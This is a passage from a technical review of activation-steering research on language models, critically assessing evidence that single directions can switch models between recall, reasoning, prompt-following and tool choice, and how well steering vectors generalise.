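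The results across tasks are much weaker. Neurons from the colour task had little effect on the sums, where 69.2% of memorised answers and 87% of generalised answers did not change. Neurons from the sums did as well as the colour task's own neurons when pushing towards generalisation, but they turned only 22.8% of generalised colour answers into memorised ones. A direction for memorisation in general should work both ways on both tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that the neurons from the sums are more specialised for the two behaviours, so they transfer better. It is also possible that those neurons disturb the colour task in a way that favours its more common answer.

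They compared these tests with a random intervention, which produced neither behaviour on any prompt. They take this as evidence that arbitrary changes do not steer the model. But the random shifts were probably much larger than the real ones. For the control, they selected the same number of neurons at random and shifted each by an amount drawn uniformly between −v and v, where v was the largest shift in the real intervention. The typical size (root mean square) of such a shift is v/√3, or about 0.58v. If the real shifts were typically a tenth of v, the random ones would have been nearly six times as large.

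The random intervention damages the model so much that it no longer gives a recognisable answer. It is therefore not a matched control, and it can't measure how often a milder random push would have made the model switch. A better control would shift the same neurons by the same amounts, but choose at random whether to raise or lower each one. Huang and colleagues report the random intervention only for the retrained adapter and the tests across tasks, so the original switching rates have no control.

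They also argue that the distinction comes from the pretrained model, because the differences are much larger in the outputs of the frozen weights than in those of the adapter. But the frozen weights in later layers work on activations that the adapter has already changed in earlier ones, so a large difference there could begin in the adapter and grow in later layers. The researchers could test the claim by looking for the same differences in LLaMA before any fine-tuning, although that model would not know the planted associations.

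### The choice between the prompt and stored knowledge

Other researchers put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for the capital, without planting anything in training. The model can answer from the prompt (London) or from stored knowledge (Warsaw).

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) did this with 62,992 combinations of countries and capitals. Models gave the stored answer more often for countries that appear often in the training data. Larger models also gave it more often, up to the largest tested, at 2.8 billion parameters. Each attention module consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head adds its own update to the residual stream, so they could measure how much each head raised the score of one city relative to the other.

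In Pythia-1.4b, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, Yu and colleagues found a head that favoured the stored answer over the one in the prompt. Multiplying part of its output by −0.7 increased answers from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and cut stored answers from 43% to 4%. The opposite change raised stored answers only to 50%. On CounterFact, a collection of facts on many subjects, the same changes reduced both kinds of answer and produced more invalid ones. The head mostly promotes words about geography, so it is closer to a store of capital cities than to a general switch between stored answers and answers from the prompt.

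Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a more general mechanism. The two prompts in each of their pairs contain the same false statement as context and the same question, and differ only in whether the instruction is to ignore the context or to use nothing else. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to follow these instructions, then swapped parts of its activations between the two prompts in a pair. Swapping the attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 changed which source the model followed, but the answer from the context became likely only after layer 24. The model therefore seems to select a source first and retrieve the answer later.

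They then searched layer 16 for a single direction that carried the choice. Instead of subtracting averages, they trained a unit vector u so that replacing one activation's component along u with the other's produced the other answer. Once they had u, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component directly:

h′ = h − (h·u)u + cu

This is ablation followed by adding a fixed amount. Setting c to 6 made the model follow the context, and setting it to −6 made it use stored knowledge.

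A pair counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer under both settings, so a model that always followed the context would score zero. Steering scored 83%, compared with 95% for the written instruction. The same direction also worked in the version of the model without this fine-tuning, where steering scored 73%. It worked in the base model when the prompt included ten examples, but without examples the base model scored 0%. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

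This is strong evidence that one direction can control which source a model uses. It includes a comparison with prompting, which Hong and colleagues lack, and the scoring rule makes it unlikely that the direction works merely by disturbing the model. But Minder and colleagues trained the direction to change answers, so the model might not normally use it to choose a source. To address this concern, they compared versions of the model and found that those that followed the instructions better also separated the two instructions more widely along the direction, with a correlation of 0.908.

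### A test with the model's own values

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested more directly whether a model uses such a direction when nobody is steering it. They varied how authoritative a false claim sounded. One prompt said the grass was definitely purple, while another reported an unverified rumour that it was. Both then asked for the colour of the grass, and the researchers compared the model's scores for 12 colours.

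They fitted the direction on different prompts, in which the claim was true, by subtracting the average activation for weakly worded claims from the average for confident ones. Both versions support the same answer, so the difference can't be a direction for "purple" as opposed to "green". This removes the answer confound that affects the planted codes.

Adding four times this difference at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of weakly worded false claims that the model followed from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the difference lowered the share for confidently worded ones from 90% to 6%. A random vector of the same size, which serves as a matched control, had a smaller effect. Steering did not simply favour one colour. Among the 12 candidate answers, the colour named in the prompt gained most in 76% of cases, and its place in the list varied.

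Steering by three or four times the natural difference takes the model well outside its usual range, so Shih and colleagues also swapped natural values between two prompts that made the same false claim with different levels of authority. They replaced each activation's component along the direction with the other's, and repeated the swap at eight layers. Their measure, "gap closure", is the sum of the two swaps' effects divided by the original difference in behaviour. A complete exchange would score 200%, since each swap could close the whole gap.

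Gap closure was 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, and close to zero for random directions. On average, a swap therefore moved the model's behaviour about 34%, 28% and 15% of the way to its behaviour on the other prompt, respectively. The models use these directions, but the directions account for less than half of the effect of authority.

Adding a second direction at each layer raised the average effect of a swap on new colour questions in Qwen from 33% to 69%. But directions refitted to shuffled authority labels did at least as well in all 99 attempts. The extra direction affects which answer the model chooses without being specific to authority.

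The directions also depended on the subject. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction fitted on those questions closed 57% of the gap, but one fitted on colours closed only 9%. In a test with countries and US states, directions from one set of facts detected authority in the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995, but the largest effect of any swap was 0.038. A larger intervention might still have worked, because that test swapped values at only one layer at a time, which also has a weaker effect within the colour task.

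Researchers can control the same choice without finding a direction. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) uses small additional models to increase or decrease a larger model's reliance on context. At a setting of −2, a score for this reliance fell by 15.9 points in a LLaMA model and 32.8 in a Qwen model. Smooth control over behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how a model makes the choice internally.

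### Why following the prompt is not reasoning

It is tempting to treat answers from the prompt as reasoning and answers from stored knowledge as recall. But where the information comes from and whether the model has to work anything out are separate questions:

| Source | No working needed | Working needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The prompt states that the capital of France is London, and the model answers "London". | Rose is a crimson eagle and Vicky is an eagle, so the model answers "crimson". |
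| Stored knowledge | The model answers "Paris". | The model recalls who wrote *Hamlet*, then where Shakespeare was born. |

Most tests of context against memory compare the two cells on the left. Copying "London" from the previous sentence takes no more reasoning than recalling "Paris", and arguably less. The planted-colour pairs compare the top right cell with a stored association, so the model changes both where it gets the answer and how it reaches it. A direction found from those pairs could represent either change.

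In one task from Minder and colleagues, the model sees an expression such as (5 + 1)/2 and a statement that 5 = 9. The answer is 3 if the model uses its stored knowledge and 5 if it uses the statement in the prompt. It has to calculate in both cases, and steering changes which number goes into the calculation. The researchers note that their direction works better when the model can copy the answer from the prompt, and they leave open how far the model can use the prompt's information as one step in a longer chain of reasoning.

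Giving up a stored answer doesn't require reasoning either. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models disregarded their learned answers in more than 60% of cases when a passage was added to the prompt, even when the passage was irrelevant and so couldn't help them work out the answer.

A direction for relying on the prompt might also separate Hong and colleagues' reasoning questions from their recall questions, because a GSM8K problem supplies the numbers the model needs, whereas a PopQA question supplies almost nothing beyond the name of its subject. Researchers could check this by comparing that direction with Hong and colleagues' reasoning direction in Gemma-2 9B or Mistral-7B-v0.3, which both teams studied. A high cosine between the two at the same layer would mean that the supposed reasoning direction is partly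 a direction for using the prompt, while a cosine near zero would count against that explanation.

A more demanding test examines how the model uses the information it has supposedly adopted. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed the activation for one written state while leaving the text unchanged. On two versions of the task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's result changed accordingly.

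The researchers got a different result with ordinary steering vectors, which they used to make Qwen put verbs into the past tense and Llama translate English into Spanish. Vectors as large as the natural difference between a prompt that elicits the task and one that doesn't had almost no effect. The vectors that worked were 77 times that size for Qwen and 26 times for Llama. A vector that large may produce the right answer without putting the model in the state it is normally in when doing the task.

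The same kind of test would work for the sum with 5 = 9. Researchers could steer the model towards the prompt, check that it answers 5, and then change the problem to (5 + 1) − 2. A model that calculates with the new value should answer 8.

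## What steering must do to count as control

Anyone who claims that a direction controls whether a model recalls or reasons needs more evidence than a changed answer or a higher score. Six tests cover the main alternatives:

- Steering changes how the model produces its answer, not only how often the answer is right.
- Pushing the other way has the opposite effect. Almost any large disturbance makes a model recall less, so a direction that only suppresses recall may just be doing damage.
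- A stronger push has a larger effect, until the push is so strong that the output breaks down.
- The effect is larger than that of a matched random control, and the method does at least as well as a plain instruction such as "work this out step by step".
- The model's other abilities survive.
- The method works without a label for the type of question, which Hong and colleagues needed to choose the sign of each push.

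### Dynamic Mode Steering

Zhang's method, Dynamic Mode Steering, uses a linear probe to estimate how much the model is relying on memory, then sets the steering strength based on that estimate. It doesn't need a label for the question.

To label examples for the probe, Zhang sampled 50 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.8, which makes the model's choice of words moderately random. He then calculated the average edit distance across all 1,225 pairs of answers. Edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other. He kept the memory prompts with a low average distance and the reasoning prompts with a high one.

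The paper's main text describes several kinds of prompt, but its appendix names only two sources, GSM8K for the generalisation examples and TruthfulQA for the memorisation examples. TruthfulQA is a collection of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. The 50 samples therefore only filter two groups that already differ in topic and in their use of numbers. The labelling rule excludes GSM8K problems with repetitive answers and TruthfulQA questions with varied answers, which could have separated the way of answering from the kind of question.

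Edit distance also depends on length. Two five-token answers differ by at most five edits, while two 100-token solutions that differ in a tenth of their tokens are about ten edits apart. Zhang does not mention dividing by length. Without that correction, long solutions count as more varied than short answers even if the model writes almost the same solution every time.

Zhang chose the layer by activation patching. Zhang ran the model on a new GSM8K problem, which it solved, and on a TruthfulQA question, which it answered with a misconception. Zhang then copied activations from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, and looked for the layer where this changed the memorised answer to the correct one. This was layer 22 in Llama-3 8B and layer 55 in Llama-3 70B.

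Patching is informative when the two prompts differ in one respect, as in Minder and colleagues' pairs, where only the instruction changed. Here the prompts have nothing in common. An activation from a problem about muffins contains no information about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so it is unclear how copying it could produce the correct answer about knuckles. Copying it might instead make the model continue with the muffin problem. In that case, the chosen layer would be one where the activation already largely determines the output, whatever the two prompts are about. Patching between two TruthfulQA questions would test this. If the same layer were selected, it would have no special connection to the difference between recall and reasoning.

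The method then changes the activation at that layer:

h′ = h + α · m · v/‖v‖

Here v is the mean-difference direction from memorisation to generalisation, and m is the probe's estimated probability that the model is memorising. Zhang set α to 1.4, so the activation moves 1.26 units along v when m is 0.9 and 0.07 units when m is 0.05.

Zhang compared the method with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and with contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that a strong model rates more highly than a weak one does. HellaSwag, the third benchmark, asks for the most plausible ending to a passage. The table gives the scores in per cent:

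| Model | Benchmark | Greedy | Contrastive | Dynamic Mode Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | GSM8K | 62.1 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | TruthfulQA | 55.4 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | HellaSwag | 85.3 | 86.1 | 87.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | GSM8K | 81.5 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | TruthfulQA | 68.9 | 70.5 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | HellaSwag | 92.4 | 93.0 | 94.2 |

The 70-billion-parameter model is far larger than the models used in most of the other evidence, and the method helped it almost as much as it helped the smaller one. The gains were largest on the two benchmarks used to derive the steering direction.

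The GSM8K gains are hard to reconcile with the formula. Zhang trained the probe to give GSM8K problems a score near 0, so steering should barely affect them. Yet in the 8B model, accuracy rose by 6.2 points on GSM8K, almost as much as the 6.4 points on TruthfulQA, where scores should be near 1. The probe may often misclassify GSM8K problems as memorisation, or its score may rise as the model writes its solution. The average probe score on each benchmark would help show what happened. Zhang also mentions in the appendix tuning a second setting, λ, that does not appear in the formula, so part of the effect may come from a step the formula omits.

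Neither of the two printed examples shows a change from recall to reasoning. Without steering, the model's answer is that cracking your knuckles can lead to arthritis, and with steering, it is that there is no such link. The model could have recalled either claim, and nothing in the second answer suggests reasoning.

In the other example, a bakery sells 45 muffins on Monday, 15 fewer on Tuesday, and twice as many on Wednesday as on Tuesday, at $3 each. Under contrastive decoding, the model doubled Monday's figure instead of Tuesday's and got $495. The steered model doubled the right figure and got $405. Both answers show their working, so the difference is a corrected mistake. The steered answer also begins "Let's break this down step-by-step", as a model might if prompted to reason step by step. Zhang does not compare the method with such a prompt.

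As for the other tests, accuracy rose with the steering strength α up to a point and then fell, so the strength matters. Zhang reports no results for steering towards memorisation or along random directions. HellaSwag is the only benchmark whose data was not used to find the direction, and steering did no harm there. Dynamic Mode Steering sets its own strength, which improves on choosing the sign by dataset, but the probe may set it according to whether the text looks like a maths problem.

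### Suppressing recitation

Word-for-word recitation is easier to study because researchers can compare the output with the original text. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B-IT for the opening lines of 40 well-known books. They steered the model with directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. In 100 runs, they picked the direction, layer (9, 20 or 31) and strength (from −100 to 100) at random.

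The researchers measured recitation by the longest sequence of words that the output shared with the original in the same order, allowing gaps, as a fraction of the original's length. This fraction fell markedly once the steering strength passed about 50, whether positive or negative. No steering direction stood out, and they conclude that any perturbation reduces recitation.

The study was therefore a large test of random directions, and they passed it. Recitation is fragile because it requires many correct tokens in a row. If steering lowers the chance of each correct token from 99.9% to 98%, the chance of reciting 40 tokens without a mistake falls from 96% to 45%. A drop in recitation is therefore very weak evidence that a direction represents recall, unless random directions of the same size have less effect.

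The cost to other abilities was considerable. Suri and colleagues had the model paraphrase 50 sentences and compared the results with human paraphrases using two similarity scores, BERTScore and METEOR. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when another language model finds the text harder to predict:

| Layer steered | BERTScore | METEOR | Perplexity relative to no steering |
|---|---|---|---|
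| None | 59.42 | 33.61 | 1.00 |
| 31 | 50.29 | 21.93 | 1.79 |
| 20 | 46.04 | 17.63 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 42.18 | 13.94 | 2.17 |

METEOR fell by an average of 35% even at the least damaging layer, although the abstract calls the degradation minimal. That average includes weak steering that hardly affected recitation, so the drop is probably larger at useful strengths.

Steering at layer 31 left scores on reasoning questions about dates, logical deduction and sarcasm near the unsteered level, while steering at layers 9 and 20 lowered them considerably once the strength passed 50. Steering late in the network can therefore stop recitation while preserving some reasoning.

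Steering can stop a model from reciting without making it reason. When Suri and colleagues asked for the opening of the first Harry Potter book, some steered answers were gibberish and others changed the characters' surname. A direction associated with San Francisco produced an opening about a chilly morning in that city, but like the other answers, it required no reasoning.

### Steering compared with instructions

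Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The task was to make Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters work a concept into their answers to ordinary requests. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for addressing the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

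score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with two 2s and a 1 gets 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. The researchers also tested how well the methods detect a concept in a text:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
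| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Mean differences and linear probes detected the concepts equally well, but neither steered well, and the probe steered worse than the mean difference. Detecting a concept well is again poor evidence of being able to control it. The score for word counts suggests that most of the labels can be predicted from wording alone, much as they could for Nabi's questions.

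Prompting has an advantage here, since a model can easily obey an instruction to mention a bridge. An instruction to stop recalling and start reasoning may be harder to follow. Prompting's advantage did vary by task in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), which steers with a set of directions instead of one. Prompting beat this method on AxBench, but the method beat prompting on TruthfulQA, BIG5 and Emotion in all three models tested.

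Other work from 2026 narrows the gap on AxBench. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that sparse-autoencoder directions come close to LoRA when researchers use labelled data to select them. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that the usual way of steering, which applies the same push at every token, imitates a prompt poorly. It describes a method that imitates what a prompt does to the activations by varying the strength for each token. This method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench, but prompting remains better on IFEval, which tests more complex instructions.

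In the broadest comparison so far, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measured side effects on, among other things, knowledge, maths, refusals, social bias and truthfulness. Every activation steering method that expressed the concepts better than prompting also did more damage overall. In the 2-billion-parameter model, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 points and lowered relevance by 0.11. A version of the prompt-imitating method raised the concept score by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48. The mean difference raised the concept score by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26.

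They also found that weak pushes towards a concept sometimes improved the model's performance on unrelated tests, and that reversing the push removed or reversed the improvement. Hong and colleagues' best evidence was a similar pattern, in which small pushes one way raised accuracy and small pushes the other way lowered it. This pattern shows that the direction matters, but not that it represents reasoning, because directions for unrelated concepts can produce the same pattern.

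### Why a choice of tool may be easier to steer

Mean differences can work very well for some choices. A language model acting as an agent calls tools, such as a weather service or a calculator, by writing their names. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the last-token activations over two or three example requests for each of 15 tools. To switch the model from one tool to another, they added 0.7 times the difference between the two tools' averages to the activation for a new request. They added it once, at the last layer, before the model wrote anything.

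When steered, eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters called the target tool in 56–78% of the 210 ordered pairs of tools, compared with 0–1% without steering. Random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs. Each pair appears in both orders, so the experiment tests steering in both directions.

An earlier abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reported switch rates of 77–100% across 12 models, with prompts that asked for a single call. Much of the difference between the versions seems to come from scoring. The revised version counts a switch only if the model writes the tool's full name. If the first token alone counts, the eight larger models still score 81–100%.

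Under the stricter scoring, the method can switch at most 165 of the 210 tool pairs, or 79%, because a push at the last layer can change only the first token of the answer. Four of the tools have names that begin with "get", and the push cannot turn one of these into another, which rules out 12 pairs. It can turn each of the other 11 tools into only one of the four, which rules out 33 more. In the three best models, the push switched 161 to 163 of the remaining 165 pairs.

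At the last layer, steering works by making the target's first token more likely. To check whether this was also true earlier in the network, the researchers removed the parts of the direction that raise the scores of the tools' names, then scaled the remainder back to its original length. At the last layer, at most two of the 210 pairs still switched. In the middle layers of the three models they examined, 92–100% of the switches remained, so the direction affects the choice of tool there before the model chooses a word. The earlier abstract had attributed almost all the effect to the target's first token. Hong and colleagues could run the same check to see whether their direction does more than make digits or phrases such as "step by step" more likely.

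As the researchers scaled the direction up, the activation moved smoothly away from one tool's average and towards the other's, but the model's tool call switched abruptly. A sudden change in the answer is therefore no evidence of two separate modes inside the model. For the same reason, the test for strength should use the model's scores for the possible answers as well as its final answer.

A choice between tools is easier to steer than a choice between recall and reasoning. The prompt lists the options, and the model must pick one by writing a short name. Every later token can depend on that name, so steering the choice once is enough. In one example, steering switched a request for the weather in Tokyo from the weather tool to the search tool, and the model then wrote "weather in Tokyo" as the search query. The model adapted the rest of the call in much the same way when the researchers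 supplied the new name without steering, so the written name may explain the adaptation.

Unlike tools, recall and reasoning have no names for the model to write. Both can occur in one answer, and reasoning has to continue over many layers or many tokens. The tool study also suggests that steering gets less reliable as the target gets more specific. Steering never switched the model between near-synonyms such as "send email" and "send message". With real programming interfaces from a collection called ToolBench, it usually led to the right domain, such as finance, but to the right interface only about a third of the time. Attempts to control the values in a call or the output format failed.

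Switching the tool name did not always switch the task either. When Gemma 3 4B was asked to translate "hello" into French and steering made it call the calculator, it wrote a command to translate "hello" as the expression to calculate.

Steering that appears to induce reasoning could work by changing how the answer begins. A model that starts with "Let's break this down step-by-step" will probably go on to write steps, whether the opening came from steering, an instruction or chance. Researchers could test this by giving the unsteered model the first few words of the steered answer and letting it finish. If accuracy rises as much as it does with steering, then steering only changed the opening, and the rest of the answer followed from those words.

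### Separate components for recall and reasoning

If different parts of a model carry out recall and reasoning, a single direction could at most select between them. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for such parts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They identified layers, attention heads and neurons that responded differently to 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, then disabled each set and measured the change in accuracy:

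| Components disabled | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall set | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning set | −3% | −14% |
| Random set of equal size | −2% | −2% |

Each set mattered mainly for one kind of task, and the random set mattered little for either. This is better evidence of separation than a drop in one task alone, which could just mean that the task is more fragile. But if the figures are percentage points on 30 questions, each large drop is only four or five questions.

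The prompts also differ in more than whether they require recall or reasoning. One recall prompt asks for the capital of France. The matching reasoning prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The reasoning prompt is almost three times as long and contains its own answer. Other reasoning prompts were translation puzzles in languages such as Chickasaw, which look nothing like the capital questions. Differences this large make it unsurprising that 74% of the attention heads showed a preference.

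The paper is inconsistent about where recall and reasoning happen. Fartale and colleagues say that early layers support recall and later ones support reasoning, but the layers they found to be consistently specialised for reasoning are 1, 2 and 18 out of 28, and they list layers 19 and 25 under recall. In the abstract they claim the same pattern in LLaMA-3 and Mistral, but they experimented only on the Qwen model and, in the conclusion, leave the other two to future work.

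Merullo and colleagues provide stronger evidence from editing weights. They removed specialised weight directions from OLMo-2 7B and left logical reasoning intact. The removal also worked on a separate set of historical quotations, reducing exact recitation from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method, which uses examples of memorised text to learn what to remove, only reduced it to 60%.

In the 7B model, a simpler edit that removed the directions contributing least to each weight matrix cut recitation of the quotations to 17.5%, so this result did not require the measure of specialisation. In the 1B model, the original edit worked better, cutting recitation to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit.

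The activations also give some reason to doubt that recitation lies along one direction. Merullo and colleagues ranked the directions entering the MLP at layer 22 by how much the model's predictions depend on them across many texts. Directions in the lower half of the ranking were 23.1% more active on memorised passages than on other text, while those in the top tenth were 26% more active on the other text. This difference is an average over a large share of the directions, so one of them could still account for much of it, but the method gives no sign that one does.

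The edit also had different effects on questions that Hong and colleagues group together. Accuracy on the maths questions in MMLU-Pro fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy on the computer science questions barely changed, from 26.1% to 26.3%. Many questions in both subjects would count as reasoning under the GPT-4o rubric. If the maths and computer science questions depend on different weights, a direction that separates both from recall questions does not correspond to a single mechanism.

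Even if recall and reasoning use separate components, a single direction could still select between them. Minder and colleagues found a direction that does this for context and stored knowledge. To look for a similar one here, researchers could apply the weight edit and then steer the edited model towards recall. If the direction works by engaging the removed weights, it should lose most of its effect on recitation. If steering still restored the memorised passages, the direction would have to work through some other part of the model.

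## Whether a direction works on new inputs

A direction that steers a model on one set of prompts may fail on another. The new prompts can be held-out examples from the same dataset, such as GSM8K problems not used to fit the direction. They can also be the same task in different words or another language, or a different task, such as logic puzzles for a direction fitted on sums. Most of the general evidence concerns directions for opinions and personality traits, but it shows what to check in a direction for recall and reasoning.

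### How an average hides failures

The mean effect of steering can look like a success even when many prompts move the wrong way. Suppose steering moves 70 of 100 prompts by +2 and the other 30 by −2, where positive is the intended direction. The mean is (70 × 2 − 30 × 2)/100 = +0.8.

The effect of steering is usually measured by the change in the difference between the model's scores for the intended answer and the alternative, before the scores are converted to probabilities. A change of +2 multiplies the odds of the intended answer by e², or about 7.4. If the model starts undecided on 100 prompts, and steering changes the difference by +2 on 70 of them and −2 on the other 30, the probability of the intended answer rises from 50% to 88% on the 70 and falls to 12% on the 30. The average is 65%, the same as if steering had raised the probability to 65% on every prompt.

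### New examples from the same dataset

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this variation prompt by prompt in Llama-2-7b-chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-chat. In most of their 40 datasets, the model picks answer A or B to say whether it would agree with a statement. To get each direction, they averaged the activations at the letter of the wanted answer and subtracted the average at the letter of the unwanted one. They fitted each direction on 40% of a dataset, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining half.

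The researchers steered the model on each test question at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the resulting differences in answer scores. A positive slope means steering works as intended. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions. They read the scores directly instead of sampling answers, so random sampling did not cause the negative slopes.

Whether the wanted answer is labelled A or B explains part of the variation. Tan and colleagues used each label equally often, but some datasets were still easier to steer when the wanted answer was A, and others when it was B. Balancing the letters stops the direction from favouring one of them, but it doesn't make the model equally responsive to both. This matters for the results of Hong and colleagues, whose largest gains came on MMLU-Pro, where the options have letters. If a base model overuses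 one letter, steering it in any direction that spreads its answers more evenly could make it more accurate.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 of these datasets with Llama-2-7B-chat. For each dataset, they fitted directions on 250 questions and tested them on 500. They compared seven kinds of training prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five solved examples or the answer letter. All seven helped on average, but each moved 29–43% of the test questions the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% in some datasets to 50% in others. These shares count any shift the wrong way, however small, so many of the shifts may not have changed the model's answer.

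Directions fitted to the same behaviour with different kinds of prompt had cosines of 0.07 to 0.86 with each other but steered about equally well. Successful steering therefore does not show that a behaviour has a single direction. Some of the difference arises because some activations came from before the answer letter and others from after it. Directions refitted on 200 to 500 random examples had cosines above 0.99, so small samples do not explain the difference. Directions fitted on only 5 to 30 examples varied widely.

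### What predicts success

Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the activation changes from individual examples pointed in similar directions. Suppose that changing the answer to one question changes the activation by (3, 1), and changing the answer to another changes it by (3, −1). The average change is (3, 0), and each change has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If the changes are (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, the average is (1, 0) and the cosines are only 0.32, so the average describes neither example well.

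Better separation between the two groups of activations also predicted larger effects and fewer reversals. Braun and colleagues measured it with the discriminability index, which uses the same gap and variances as the AUROC formula for bell-curve scores:

d′ = gap / √(½(v₁ + v₀))

For such scores, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), so the two measures carry the same information.

This doesn't necessarily favour the reasoning direction, even though that direction separates its two groups very cleanly. Braun and colleagues compared two answers to the same question, while Hong and colleagues compared different questions, so topic alone could separate the groups. Without pairs, researchers can't calculate the agreement between individual examples, but Huang and colleagues' pairs of nearly identical prompts would allow it.

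The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that adding one constant vector is often too simple, because a behaviour's representation may not follow a straight line. If moving from recall to reasoning requires different shifts for maths and law, the average of the two may not work well for either subject.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a different predictor, which measures how directly a concept in the activations connects to the model's output. According to the paper, the effect of steering depends on how the model's final matrix turns the direction into scores for words. Across 24 families of binary concepts, the predictor correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in each of five models. It is unclear how to apply it to recall and reasoning, since neither has a fixed set of answer words.

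*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) complicates this explanation. It argues that function vectors, which make a model carry out a simple task such as giving a word's antonym, can steer a model even where the logit lens cannot read the answer from its activations. A direction for reasoning might therefore work without favouring particular words, but a high predictor score would not explain why.

### New wordings and languages

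Tan and colleagues also tested their directions under new instructions. For a dataset about whether the model believes humans are watching it, they fitted the direction with an ordinary system message, then tested it with an added sentence saying that humans were or were not watching. In other tests, the system message and the user's instruction conflicted.

Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompts were usually easy to steer under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. On average, steering was weaker under the new prompts, especially in Qwen. The rank correlation doesn't measure this drop, since it would be 1 even if every effect shrank by half.

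To measure the loss, Tan and colleagues compared each transferred direction with one fitted under the new prompt:

relative steerability = effect of the transferred direction / effect of the direction fitted there

A ratio of 1 means the transferred direction works as well as the local one. Cases where the local effect was below 0.25 were left out, because dividing by a number close to zero makes the ratio mostly noise.

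Directions transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. The correlation between relative steerability and the difference in behaviour was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. These correlations are weak, but they suggest a practical problem, since people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

Function vectors seem less sensitive to wording. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested them on all 56 ordered pairs of eight prompt templates. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on antonyms was 73.8% with the original template and 74.4% with the others. On naming a country's capital, a recall task, it fell only from 66.5% to 63.2%. The largest drop was 17.6 percentage points, for translating English into Spanish. These figures cover only tasks on which steering had already worked with the original template, and they use the best layer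 and strength. They show that steering a model towards retrieving capitals can still work when the prompt is reworded, but not that steering it towards recall in general would.

Translating an input changes it more than rewording it does. Yang and colleagues measure how well steering transfers across languages by dividing its average effect in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish by its effect in English. They keep the steering strength fixed and subtract the unsteered model's score in each language, so a model's weaker Korean does not count as a failure of steering. A ratio of 0.5 could mean that steering has half the effect it has in English in all four languages, or that it has the full effect in two and none in the other two.

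### New tasks

A direction can appear to fail on a new task because no direction steers the model on that task. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested directions meant to make a model's written reasoning acknowledge a cue in the prompt. In Qwen-3.5 9B, steering worked consistently only on GPQA, a collection of difficult science questions, but directions fitted on any of the datasets worked there. The test set mattered more than the dataset used to fit the direction, which is consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that how well steering works depends mostly on the dataset.

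The cosine similarity between directions did not explain which ones transferred to other datasets. In Gemma-3 12B, a direction from one dataset worked on the others even though it pointed a different way from their own directions. In Qwen, directions from different datasets were moderately similar, but most had little effect. A high cosine similarity between reasoning directions from two datasets would therefore not show that either direction can steer the model on the other dataset.

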